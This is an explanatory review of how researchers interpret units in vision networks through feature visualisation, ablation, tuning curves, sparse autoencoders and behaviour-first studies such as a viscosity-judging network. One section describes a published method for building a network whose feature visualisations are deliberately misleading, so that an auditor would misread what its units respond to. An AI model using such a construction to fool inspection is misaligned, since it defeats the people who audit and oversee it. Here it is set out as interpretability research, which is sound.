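An image synthesised for a V4 neuron shows what excites the neuron, but not what the rest of the brain does with its activity. The same limit applies to a unit in a vision network. The weights leading into the unit determine which images excite it, and the weights leading out determine how its response affects the network's answer. Researchers study the input side with feature visualisation, which generates an image that excites the unit as strongly as possible, and the output side with ablation, which switches the unit off. A unit's preferred image reveals its role only if the unit's effect on the answer matches what excites it.

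### Finding a preferred image and removing a unit

Feature visualisation usually begins with an image x of random noise. The computer calculates how much the unit's response r(x) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the response,

x ← x + η · ∇r(x),

where ∇r(x), the gradient, is the list of those sensitivities and η sets the size of the step. After many such steps, the image excites the unit far more than ordinary photographs do. For a convolutional filter, r(x) is usually the average response over all positions. Without further rules the result tends to look like fine-grained static, so researchers add terms that favour smoother or more natural images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* that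 these additions may affect how faithfully the image shows what drives the unit.

In an ablation, the experimenter fixes one unit's response at zero for every image, leaving all other weights unchanged, and compares the network's accuracy on a set of test photographs with that of the intact network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units at their average response reduced accuracy more than fixing them at zero. Rectified units output zero for many images, so zero may be a less unusual input to later layers than the average response.

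### Small losses overall, large losses for some classes

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether the units with the clearest preferences matter most. They measured a unit's preference for one class of image by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean response to the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean response to all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

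In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on tiny photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were again no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for a unit's best input, "may be misleading". But they measured selectivity only for classes, and left open whether units selective for simpler features, such as curves, would give the same result.

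In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but also measured how much accuracy fell in each class. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit in its fifth layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

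The two studies are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over classes. Losing 23 points of accuracy in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. The table shows two made-up units in a network with 100 equally common classes.

| | Bed unit | General unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response to its best class | 9 | 5.5 |
| Mean response to other classes | 1 | 4.5 |
| Selectivity | 0.8 | 0.1 |
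| Accuracy lost in its best class | 20 points | 0.5 points |
| Accuracy lost in each other class | 0 | 0.5 points |
| Overall accuracy lost | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

The general unit matters more than twice as much as the bed unit for overall accuracy, but the bed unit matters forty times as much when measured by the accuracy loss in its worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues found the same reversal in the scene network, where removing more selective units caused smaller overall losses but larger losses in a single class.

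When a unit is removed, the largest loss of accuracy among hundreds of classes is partly due to chance. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images for each of 365 scene classes. If removing a unit changed the outcome for a random 5 per cent of images, as often for the better as for the worse, the worst-affected class would still lose about 5 points. For more than half of the fifth-layer units, removal lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points, which is more than chance would produce under these assumptions. The same calculation for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes but only 50 test images for each, gives a chance loss of about 10 points.

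As a further control, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a layer's responses, so that each new axis combined many units, then removed one axis at a time. The worst losses were smaller than those from removing individual units, so class-specific information in these networks is concentrated more in individual units than in arbitrary combinations of them.

Ablating one unit at a time can still miss a unit's contribution if other units do the same job. If either of two bed units is enough to recognise a bedroom, accuracy drops only when both are removed. Zhou and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

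Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by adding a term to the training objective that raised or lowered class selectivity. Their follow-up, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), concludes that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes impairs them. This is a different question from the one ablation tests, because a finished network may depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even though the same architecture could have learned to recognise them without one. Timing also seems to matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data.

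### Whether people can predict a unit from its preferred image

If a preferred image explains a unit, a person who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two images would excite a unit more strongly. People who were shown synthetic preferred images as a guide were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were right even more often when the guide was photographs that excited the unit.

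After this result, feature visualisation still had one possible advantage, which is that a synthetic image is supposed to isolate what causes a unit to respond. Dogs' eyes usually appear together with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a unit responds to. To test this advantage, Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly excited a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. The square reduced the unit's response as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought would excite it more.

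People scored 67 per cent with synthetic reference images and between 66 and 67 per cent with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. With no reference images, they scored 60 per cent. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Simple rules that ignored the unit also worked fairly well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63 per cent, as did choosing the one whose square covered the plainer region.

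A preferred image therefore adds some information, but on average little more than a person could guess from the photograph itself. Results varied widely between units. For a few, including one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, people did well with almost any kind of reference image. The covering squares also had a fixed size and shape, so they often couldn't hide one feature cleanly. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the claim that synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs do.

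Later tests with human observers suggest that progress in computer vision has not by itself made single units easier for people to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared networks that differed in size, training data, architecture and training method, and none of these differences helped.

### Preferred images unrelated to normal behaviour

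Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and built networks whose preferred images were deliberately false. They added a few units to InceptionV1 so that a new output unit, A, would respond to feathers in photographs but have a doughnut as its preferred image. The trick uses an existing feather unit F, an existing doughnut unit D, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the circuit is

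B = max(0, D − kE),
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)),
A = B + C.

Let k be 100. A photograph of a feather might give F = 8, D = 0 and E = 1, so B is 0, C is 8 and A is 8. A photograph of a doughnut might give F = 0, D = 9 and E = 1, so A, B and C are all 0. Feature visualisation starts from noise, where E = 0. This makes C 0 and A equal to D, so every step that raises A also makes the image more like a doughnut. The classifier E distinguishes photographs from synthetic images well because the synthetic ones look unnatural at every step.

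Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole output layer and could replace the units' preferred images with each other's or with the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a second method, which needs no classifier, they gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical preferred images without changing the network's accuracy.

This matters to an auditor who receives a network from someone with something to hide. But ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They chose output units because the correct label of each is known. For a class such as cats, they compared how every earlier layer responded to cat photographs and to the cat unit's preferred image. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, responses to the preferred image resembled responses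 to cat photographs about as little as responses to photographs of other classes did. The similarity increased only in the last third.

Responses in the very early layers could differ without it mattering, because a synthetic cat may have odd colours and textures but the right parts. A difference in the middle layers matters more, since units there are supposed to signal those parts. The preferred image and the photographs evidently excite the cat unit by partly different routes through the network. This finding applies most directly to units at the end of a deep network. A unit three or four layers from the image can be excited by fewer routes, so its preferred image may be a better guide to its role.

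A researcher who knows which images produce a unit's highest and lowest responses also can't infer much from them about its responses to other images. If a unit's response ranges from 0 to 1, the safest guess for a new photograph is 0.5, which can be wrong by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing the two extreme images cannot guarantee a better guess, even if the experimenter also knows that the unit belongs to a neural network or that its response is a convex function of the pixels. The proof concerns the worst case. Trained units may be more predictable, but a researcher has to establish that with other stimuli. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using preferred images to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with photographs.

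### Tuning curves and lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody has an independent account of how a trained network works, so it is hard to know how often such methods mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treating each game as a behaviour.

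The lesion study removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Fewer than 400 remained, and some of these were necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist might call one of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor, but it actually performs a simple step, such as part of an addition, that happens to be essential in one of the three games and might be essential in many untested ones.

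To make tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a nerve impulse and plotted how often this happened against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but those that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it under the chip's known design. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and the transistors' activity changed with the stage of the game.

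The chip differs from a vision network in ways that make both methods more misleading on the chip. Its transistors carry out general operations, and a program stored in memory determines what those operations achieve. The same adder may update a score at one moment and a character's position at the next. An image classifier has no separate program. Each unit in a network like AlexNet applies the same weights to every image and passes its response on through fixed connections. A network is also much less fragile. Almost half of the single-transistor lesions stopped every game, while removing any single unit in the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted for their scene network lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

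Two separate measurements also support the same role for the bed unit, which is not the case for a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The photographs that excite the unit show beds, and removing it harms the recognition of rooms with beds. Zhou and colleagues tested this agreement more generally by training a simple classifier to predict, from measures of a unit's selectivity, which class its removal would harm most. On units from two networks it had not trained on, the classifier was right about 39 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for random guessing among 365 classes. Selectivity is clearly related to function in this network, but the classifier still predicted the wrong class for most units.

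The chip's lesson about tuning curves carries over with fewer changes. A unit's response can track one property of an image because that property usually accompanies another. The lesion result also carries over in one respect, because what a lesion seems to show depends on which behaviours are tested. Testing hundreds of classes is better than testing three games, but it would still give an incomplete picture of a unit that helps to recognise something outside those classes.

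A network with random weights, which Pospisil and colleagues used as a control for AlexNet, is another system with a known answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which the usual statistics found responses to human emotions.

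### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The best-supported account of individual units in a vision network concerns units that respond to a simple feature, curved lines. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten such units in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They did most of the detailed work on unit 379.

The unit's preferred image was a curve, and it was still a curve when the researchers used the program to produce a varied set of images. They then looked at photographs that excited the unit to different degrees. Many of those that excited it most showed clocks, so someone who looked only at these might have called it a clock detector. The researchers traced the response back to the previous layer and found that the clocks' curved edges caused it.

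Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the unit's responses. When the unit responded strongly, the patch almost always contained a curve in the right orientation. But the unit responded to only 11 per cent of patches, and mostly weakly, so the result depends on how much the weak responses count. The researchers multiplied the size of each response by its frequency, so that a response of 10 that occurs once in a hundred patches counts as much as a response of 1 that occurs ten times. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total output. The researchers attribute the rest to faint curves missed in the sorting and to responses triggered by noise. They give examples of the faint curves, but 45 per cent is a lot to explain in this way.

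Tuning curves provided cleaner evidence. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited the units, each unit's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and the ten units together covered most orientations. The researchers also used computer-drawn curves to vary one property at a time. The units tolerated a wide range of curvature and largely ignored colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in. Some drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Drawings of angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations. As with the V4-like units in AlexNet, drawings and photographs together make a stronger case than either alone.

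In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then used the network's weights to work out how it computes the response. Curve units in 3b receive positive weights from earlier curve units with similar orientations and negative weights from those with opposite orientations. In the layers before 3b, a curve unit also responds weakly to a curve turned through 180 degrees. The negative weights help remove this weak response in 3b, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one early unit responds with 1 to an upward curve and 0.3 to a downward one, and another does the reverse. A later unit that takes the first response and subtracts half of the second gives 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 for the upward curve. For the downward curve it gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which rectification turns into 0.

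Cammarata and colleagues used this description to build by hand an artificial network that detects curves in the same way. This is a demanding check, because if the description leaves out an essential step, the units won't work. It also comes close to one of the standards that Jonas and Kording discuss, that someone understands a part of a brain when they could replace it with a synthetic component. A curve detector is an unusually favourable case, though. Unlike a unit for youth hostels, it is in a layer near the input, its feature is easy to draw, and the researchers could follow every connection back to the pixels.

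### Units that respond to unrelated things

Even a careful description of one unit is of limited use if most units mix several unrelated features. The standard example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) helped make such units widely known. Anthropic (2023) cited the cat and car unit when it argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

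The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature with its own combination of responses. Two units can distinguish three features if a cat produces the responses (1, 1), a car (1, 0) and a dog (0, 1). Each unit responds to two of the features, so both responses are needed to identify which one is present. The scheme fails when a car and a dog appear together, because their sum, (1, 1), is the code for a cat, so it is useful only for features that rarely occur together. An experimenter who recorded only the first unit would find a puzzling preference for cats and cars, and ablating that unit would impair the network's recognition of both.

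A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It approximates a layer's responses r as a sum of learned patterns d_k, each with a strength a_k, by minimising

‖r − Σ a_k·d_k‖² + λ Σ|a_k|.

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many patterns at once. The list of patterns can be longer than the list of units. In the small example, the method would represent (1, 1) as one cat rather than a car plus a dog, because using one pattern incurs a smaller penalty than using two.

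*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the network. The ten curve units in 3b leave gaps between some of their orientations, and the autoencoder found more curve features that fill such gaps. At least some units that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to interpretable features. This is evidence that, in vision networks, recording single units can miss part of a family of features even where the single-unit account is strongest. Results from sparse autoencoders also need checking, because Méloux and colleagues list them among the methods that produce plausible results for random networks.

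### The renewed case for single units

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, reversed his earlier view in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the standard examples. In one, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog units so that later units could reassemble it. He now reports that no later unit uses that combination, so the network was not storing a hidden car feature there.

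He blames the confusing units in the last layer of InceptionV1 mainly on its architecture. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer are easy to interpret when the network has later design improvements but the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks had broader units, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate units for different kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that smaller networks have more units that respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

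This is direct evidence about vision, but Cammarata calls his essay an informal working hypothesis, and "easy to interpret" is a judgement by people who look at a unit's images. Zimmermann and colleagues showed how little such images can help people predict a response. The result is in tension with *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which found no benefit from newer architectures. The findings could both be correct, because that paper compared existing networks that differed in many ways, whereas Cammarata changed one network and focused on its last layer. Giving people the covering-square task with units from the original and the improved InceptionV1 would test his claim much more directly. Even if he is right, the original network's deep layers remain hard to interpret for researchers who study it.

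Most of the other recent evidence for single units comes only from language models. Counting positive and negative responses separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in one language model have a single or clearly dominant role, although some have mixed roles.

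The study most relevant to the difference between a unit's preferred input and its role is Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which covers only language models. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron was active for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel writer, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it contributed the word "John". In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that looks mixed from its inputs can therefore have one consistent effect. It would take a similar study of vision networks to find out whether the cat and car unit in InceptionV1 has such an effect.

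The case isn't settled for language models either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so even with a clear description of each neuron, there would still be a great many to combine.

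Single units are a good place to start in vision networks because rectification acts on each unit separately, which makes the units a special set of axes for a layer's responses rather than an arbitrary one. The rotation experiment by Zhou and colleagues confirms that these axes matter for recognition, but how much they matter depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half the units in one layer during each training step, the finished network was only 2 percentage points less accurate, but its information about each class was spread over many units and far fewer of them matched a recognisable concept. A researcher recording single units would describe the two networks very differently, although they do almost the same job almost equally well.

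## Judging the thickness of liquids: behaviour first, then units

Two networks can do the same job equally well with very different inner responses. Van Assen and colleagues found an example in a network that judges viscosity, the property that makes syrup thicker than water. Before recording from any units, they checked whether the network's judgements resembled people's. Viscosity is difficult to judge by eye because a thick liquid thrown hard enough can splash like a thin one, so an observer has to separate the effect of the liquid from that of the force acting on it.

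### Sixteen liquids in ten scenes

Van Assen and colleagues simulated liquids with 16 viscosities, each about 1.85 times the one before, ranging roughly from water to molasses. The liquids appeared in ten types of scene, such as pouring, stirring, dipping and rain, with varying speeds, lighting, colours and camera positions. This produced 100,000 movies, each with 20 frames of 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers kept the resolution low because people in earlier experiments had judged viscosity almost perfectly, which left few errors to compare with a network's.

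Sixteen people rated 800 of the movies by moving a slider between runny and thick. The network has three convolutional stages, which combine progressively longer stretches of the movie, followed by a layer of 4,096 units and a single output. The researchers trained it to estimate the true viscosity on a scale from 1 to 16. They excluded the 800 test movies and every movie of the tenth scene from training.

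Human ratings influenced the network's design, although the network was never trained on them. An automatic search chose the learning rate, filter sizes and other settings with which the network best predicted people's ratings of the same 800 movies. Most of the study describes the network that predicted those ratings best out of 100 trained copies.

### Agreement in errors as well as in successes

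For each scene and viscosity, the researchers averaged the ratings over five versions of the movie. The network's typical error in predicting the mean human rating was 1.50 steps on the 16-step scale, compared with 3.75 for random ratings. Individual observers differed from the mean by 1.99 steps on average, and only one of the 16 was closer to the mean than the network. On the tenth scene, the network's error rose to 2.05, still within the range of individual observers.

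The network beat most individuals, but it had an advantage because its ratings do not vary from trial to trial as a person's do. Choosing the best of 100 networks also helped, but only slightly, since the average error of all 100 was 1.70.

A more serious concern is that people and the network both tracked the true viscosity, so they would have agreed to some extent even if their errors had nothing in common. A partial correlation removes this shared part:

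r = (r_nh − r_np · r_hp) / √((1 − r_np²)(1 − r_hp²)).

Here r_nh is the correlation between network and human ratings, r_np the correlation between network ratings and physical viscosity, and r_hp the correlation between human ratings and physical viscosity. The study's figures are 0.88, 0.85 and 0.82, which give a partial correlation of about 0.6. The network therefore shares a good part of people's errors. For example, both did well on the fifth scene and poorly on the fourth.

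After about 30 passes through the training movies, further training slightly reduced the network's error on the true viscosity of new movies but increased its error in predicting human ratings. Van Assen and colleagues suggest that networks may first learn the most robust cues, which people also use, and later pick up subtle regularities of the simulations that people can't see. They also consider whether the effect comes from training only on computer graphics. Another possible cause is the search for the network's settings, which used runs of 25 passes and so favoured settings that produce humanlike ratings at about that point. Repeating the search with longer runs would show whether the best stopping point moves.

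### Comparing units with ready-made features

For their "virtual electrophysiology", the researchers recorded the activity of the 420 units in the convolutional stages while the network processed the 800 movies. They compared each unit's activity with 18 predictors. Fifteen were standard image measures, such as local contrast, colour saturation and motion speed, and the other three were the true viscosity, the viscosity people perceived and the type of scene.

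A unit's response is one number, while some of the image measures consist of thousands, so the two can't be correlated directly. The researchers compared differences between movies instead. If a unit responds to movies i and j with r_i and r_j, the difference is

D_ij = |r_i − r_j|.

They calculated this for every pair of movies, did the same for each predictor, and took the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. For example, a unit that responds to three movies with 1, 2 and 5 has differences of 1, 3 and 4. A feature with values of 10, 20 and 50 has differences of 10, 30 and 40, so the correlation is perfect.

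A clustering algorithm sorted the units into nine groups according to their 18 correlations. Activity in one group, mostly from the first stage, correlated with contrast, and activity in another correlated with the amount and type of motion. The researchers also identified the movies that activated the unit at the centre of each group most and least.

One group of 83 units, many of them from the third stage, matched none of the 18 predictors, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.17. But when the researchers switched off these units, the network's error grew much more than when they switched off 83 random ones, by 3.43 standard deviations of the random results. The group is evidently important for judging viscosity.

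Van Assen and colleagues describe the comparison units only as randomly selected. If they came from all 420, more than half would usually belong to the first stage, and third-stage units may matter more regardless of group. Random sets with the same mix of stages would be a fairer control. The low correlation with viscosity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the method can miss a unit that responds only to viscosity. Suppose a unit responds with 1 to a medium liquid (step 8) and with 0 to a very runny one (step 1) and a very thick one (step 16). Its responses differ by 1 between runny and medium, 1 between medium and thick, and 0 between runny and thick, while the viscosities differ by 7, 8 and 15 steps. The rank correlation between these two sets of differences is −0.87, even though viscosity completely determines the response. A tuning curve for viscosity would reveal such a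 unit.

Synthesised movies did little to explain the later stages, and they were misleading for the 4,096-unit layer. Many of that layer's preferred movies contained colour patterns that changed in step across units, which suggested that the network estimated viscosity from sequences of colours. But turning the test movies grey raised the network's error by only 7 per cent.

### The same judgements from 15 units

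Van Assen and colleagues found that the 4,096-unit layer encoded much more than viscosity. In a two-dimensional map of its responses, movies of the same scene lay together, and each of the scenes the network judged better had its own scale from runny to thick. This extra information might be necessary for judging viscosity, or it might be there only because the layer has more units than the task requires. To find out, they froze the earlier stages and retrained the layer with fewer and fewer units.

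| | 4,096 units | 15 units |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting human ratings of single movies | 2.30 steps | 2.26 steps |
| Arrangement of movies in the layer | Clusters by scene, each with its own viscosity scale | Close to a single viscosity scale |
| Correct scene names after retraining the final layers | 89 per cent | 77 per cent |

With 15 units, the judgements were as good as before, but the layer now represented mostly viscosity. Its error was slightly lower, but this difference isn't meaningful because the 15-unit layer was the best of ten. A physiologist who recorded from both layers would probably conclude that the 4,096-unit layer represented scenes and liquids, while the 15-unit layer represented viscosity. Fifteen units were enough because the previous stage had already done most of the processing. A linear decoder could predict human ratings from that stage as well as from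 the 4,096 units.

The scene-naming test measures something slightly different from the maps because the researchers retrained each layer itself for it. The percentages therefore show what each layer can learn about scenes rather than what it contained before retraining.

Training from a new random start changed the network much less than removing units did. Van Assen and colleagues compared 100 copies of the full network by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two layers arrange the same stimuli in the same way. The average was almost 1 for the first stage and 0.90 for the 4,096-unit layer. So training the same architecture on the same movies leads to similar internal representations, but performance alone does not guarantee them. The researchers therefore advise caution when using a network that behaves like people to infer what a brain area represents.

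### How loosely behaviour constrains the inner code

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out mathematically how much networks can differ internally while behaving the same. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, in which the input x produces hidden responses h = W₁x, and these produce the output y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden responses but not the output, because Q⁻¹Q cancels.

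A network can add two numbers with h = (x₁, x₂) and y = h₁ + h₂. If the first hidden unit responds ten times as strongly and the second a tenth as strongly, the output weights can compensate, so that h = (10x₁, 0.1x₂), y = 0.1h₁ + 10h₂, and every sum is the same. In the original hidden layer, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far from (0, 0). In the rescaled one, the first is a hundred times as far away as the second, so an experimenter who compares distances would conclude that the network is mainly sensitive to x₁. Braun and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a hidden layer's responses to a set of items form the outline of an elephant and the network still performs its task perfectly.

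The freedom shrinks if the network must keep its weights small or tolerate random changes in them. If every weight in the adding network varies independently by the same small amount, the variance of the resulting error for the input (1, 1) is 50 times as large in the stretched code as in the original. Braun and colleagues prove that robustness to such noise forces the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task, but robustness to noise in the input does not. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the argument to nonlinear networks, where requiring efficiency can also restore the link between a network's function and its inner code.

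*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the final layers of models with the same behaviour differ only by an invertible affine transformation. This can stretch, rotate, skew and shift the responses, but it loses no information. A linear decoder can therefore find the same information in both models, although comparing distances may still reveal different codes, as in the adding network.

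The level of detail in the task also matters. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that if two codes are equivalent for a detailed task, they are equivalent for every coarser task derived from it, but equivalence on a coarser task does not guarantee equivalence on the detailed one. Two networks that agree on viscosity may therefore still differ about the scene. An experimenter who wants to constrain the inner code through behaviour should ask for more detailed judgements, not just more of the same kind.

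Further training on a shared task may not remove a difference either. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks from identical starting weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained the same way on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their inner codes still differed by 0.139 on average, measured as 1 minus the mean CKA of two layers. In five pairs with a longer final phase, the difference was 0.190 after 50,000 updates.

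The networks in each of Mutlu's pairs were equally accurate, but they gave different answers to about 3 per cent of the images. Each was wrong on only about 1.5 per cent, so they apparently made mostly different errors, and some of the difference in their codes may reflect this. The viscosity study compared behaviour movie by movie, which is a stricter test than overall accuracy.

### The case for studying behaviour first

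In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) call behavioural research "epistemologically prior" to the study of neurons. Many inner codes can produce the same behaviour, and although recordings can distinguish between them, a recording from one circuit describes only one way of producing that behaviour. Without a careful account of the behaviour, researchers also don't know which of the countless patterns in the recording to look for.

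The paper's best example is how animals locate a sound. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that nerve fibres of different lengths delay the signals from the two ears, and that certain cells respond only when both signals arrive together. If the right ear leads by a tenth of a millisecond, the active cell is the one whose right-hand fibre adds a tenth of a millisecond more delay than its left-hand fibre. Each cell therefore stands for one direction. Physiologists later looked for this arrangement and found much of it in the barn owl, but gerbils locate sounds by a different method.

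Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone could have reached such an explanation from recordings alone. The gerbil also shows the limit of behavioural work, because researchers needed physiology to discover that the two species differ. Krakauer and colleagues accept that behavioural experiments supply the hypothesis and interventions on neurons test what causes what.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to artificial networks. It uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the parts that carry them out. A cash register adds, for example, but it may use decimal or binary numbers, and gears or silicon. The paper recommends starting with what the network computes, and warns that researchers who skip this step may assume that a network does a task as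 a person would. It also notes that, unlike with brains, people choose a network's training objective and so know part of what it computes in advance. For the viscosity network, that part was small. Its objective was to estimate true viscosity, which did not show that it would share people's errors or lose some of that agreement with more training.

### What a behavioural test can miss

*The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020) argues for starting with brain activity and deriving new terms for behaviour from it. Buzsáki objects that words such as "attention" and "imagination" come from philosophy and everyday speech, and may not each have a separate brain mechanism. If a laboratory finds three brain areas active during "greed", another can reply that the task measured selfishness or stinginess. His own example is a rhythm in the hippocampus that his teacher linked to the orienting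 response in cats and another researcher linked to voluntary movement in rats. Most of the essay dates from 2001, when a journal rejected it. In his 2020 introduction, though, Buzsáki agrees with his reviewers that better recording methods can't replace theory.

Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, replies to Krakauer and colleagues that their examples come with good theories, but most behaviours have none that could guide an experiment. A simple test can also miss what a mechanism does. Many studies had linked the lasting pair bonds of prairie voles to the hormone oxytocin, but voles bred without the oxytocin receptor still preferred their partners in the standard test, after five days together. That test missed two effects of losing the receptor. The voles showed no preference after only six hours together, and only about half of the pups born to mothers without the receptor survived,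 compared with nearly all pups of ordinary voles.

The viscosity study gives some support to both sides. Human ratings gave van Assen and colleagues a reason to examine this network, and Krakauer and colleagues could add that the study lacked a better behavioural hypothesis for the unexplained units. In earlier experiments, people's judgements of viscosity depended largely on features such as how far a liquid spreads, splashes or piles up. Van Assen and colleagues suspect that the unexplained units respond to these features, but nobody could compute the features from a movie. They propose asking people to rate the features in the same movies and comparing the units' responses with the ratings.

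However, no rating of viscosity would have revealed that group of units, or distinguished the 4,096-unit layer from its 15-unit replacement. The idea of testing scene recognition came from looking at the layer's responses. Starting with behaviour is therefore a good rule for choosing which network to study, but it doesn't justify postponing recordings once the network is running. Breaking the rule also does less harm in a network than in an animal, because the experimenter can record from every unit and run a new behavioural test on the same network the next day. *Neuroscience of Behavior*, a 2025 review, likewise treats the two approaches to the brain as complementary and neither as sufficient.

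### Moving back and forth between the two

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, alternated between the methods. Their images each contain 256 small striped patches. In half of the images, 12 patches line up to form a curved path. In the other half, the same 12 patches keep their positions but have random orientations, which rules out the local shortcuts that had made earlier contour drawings easy. Many researchers thought that detecting such a path requires connections within a layer or feedback from later layers, both of which AlexNet lacks.

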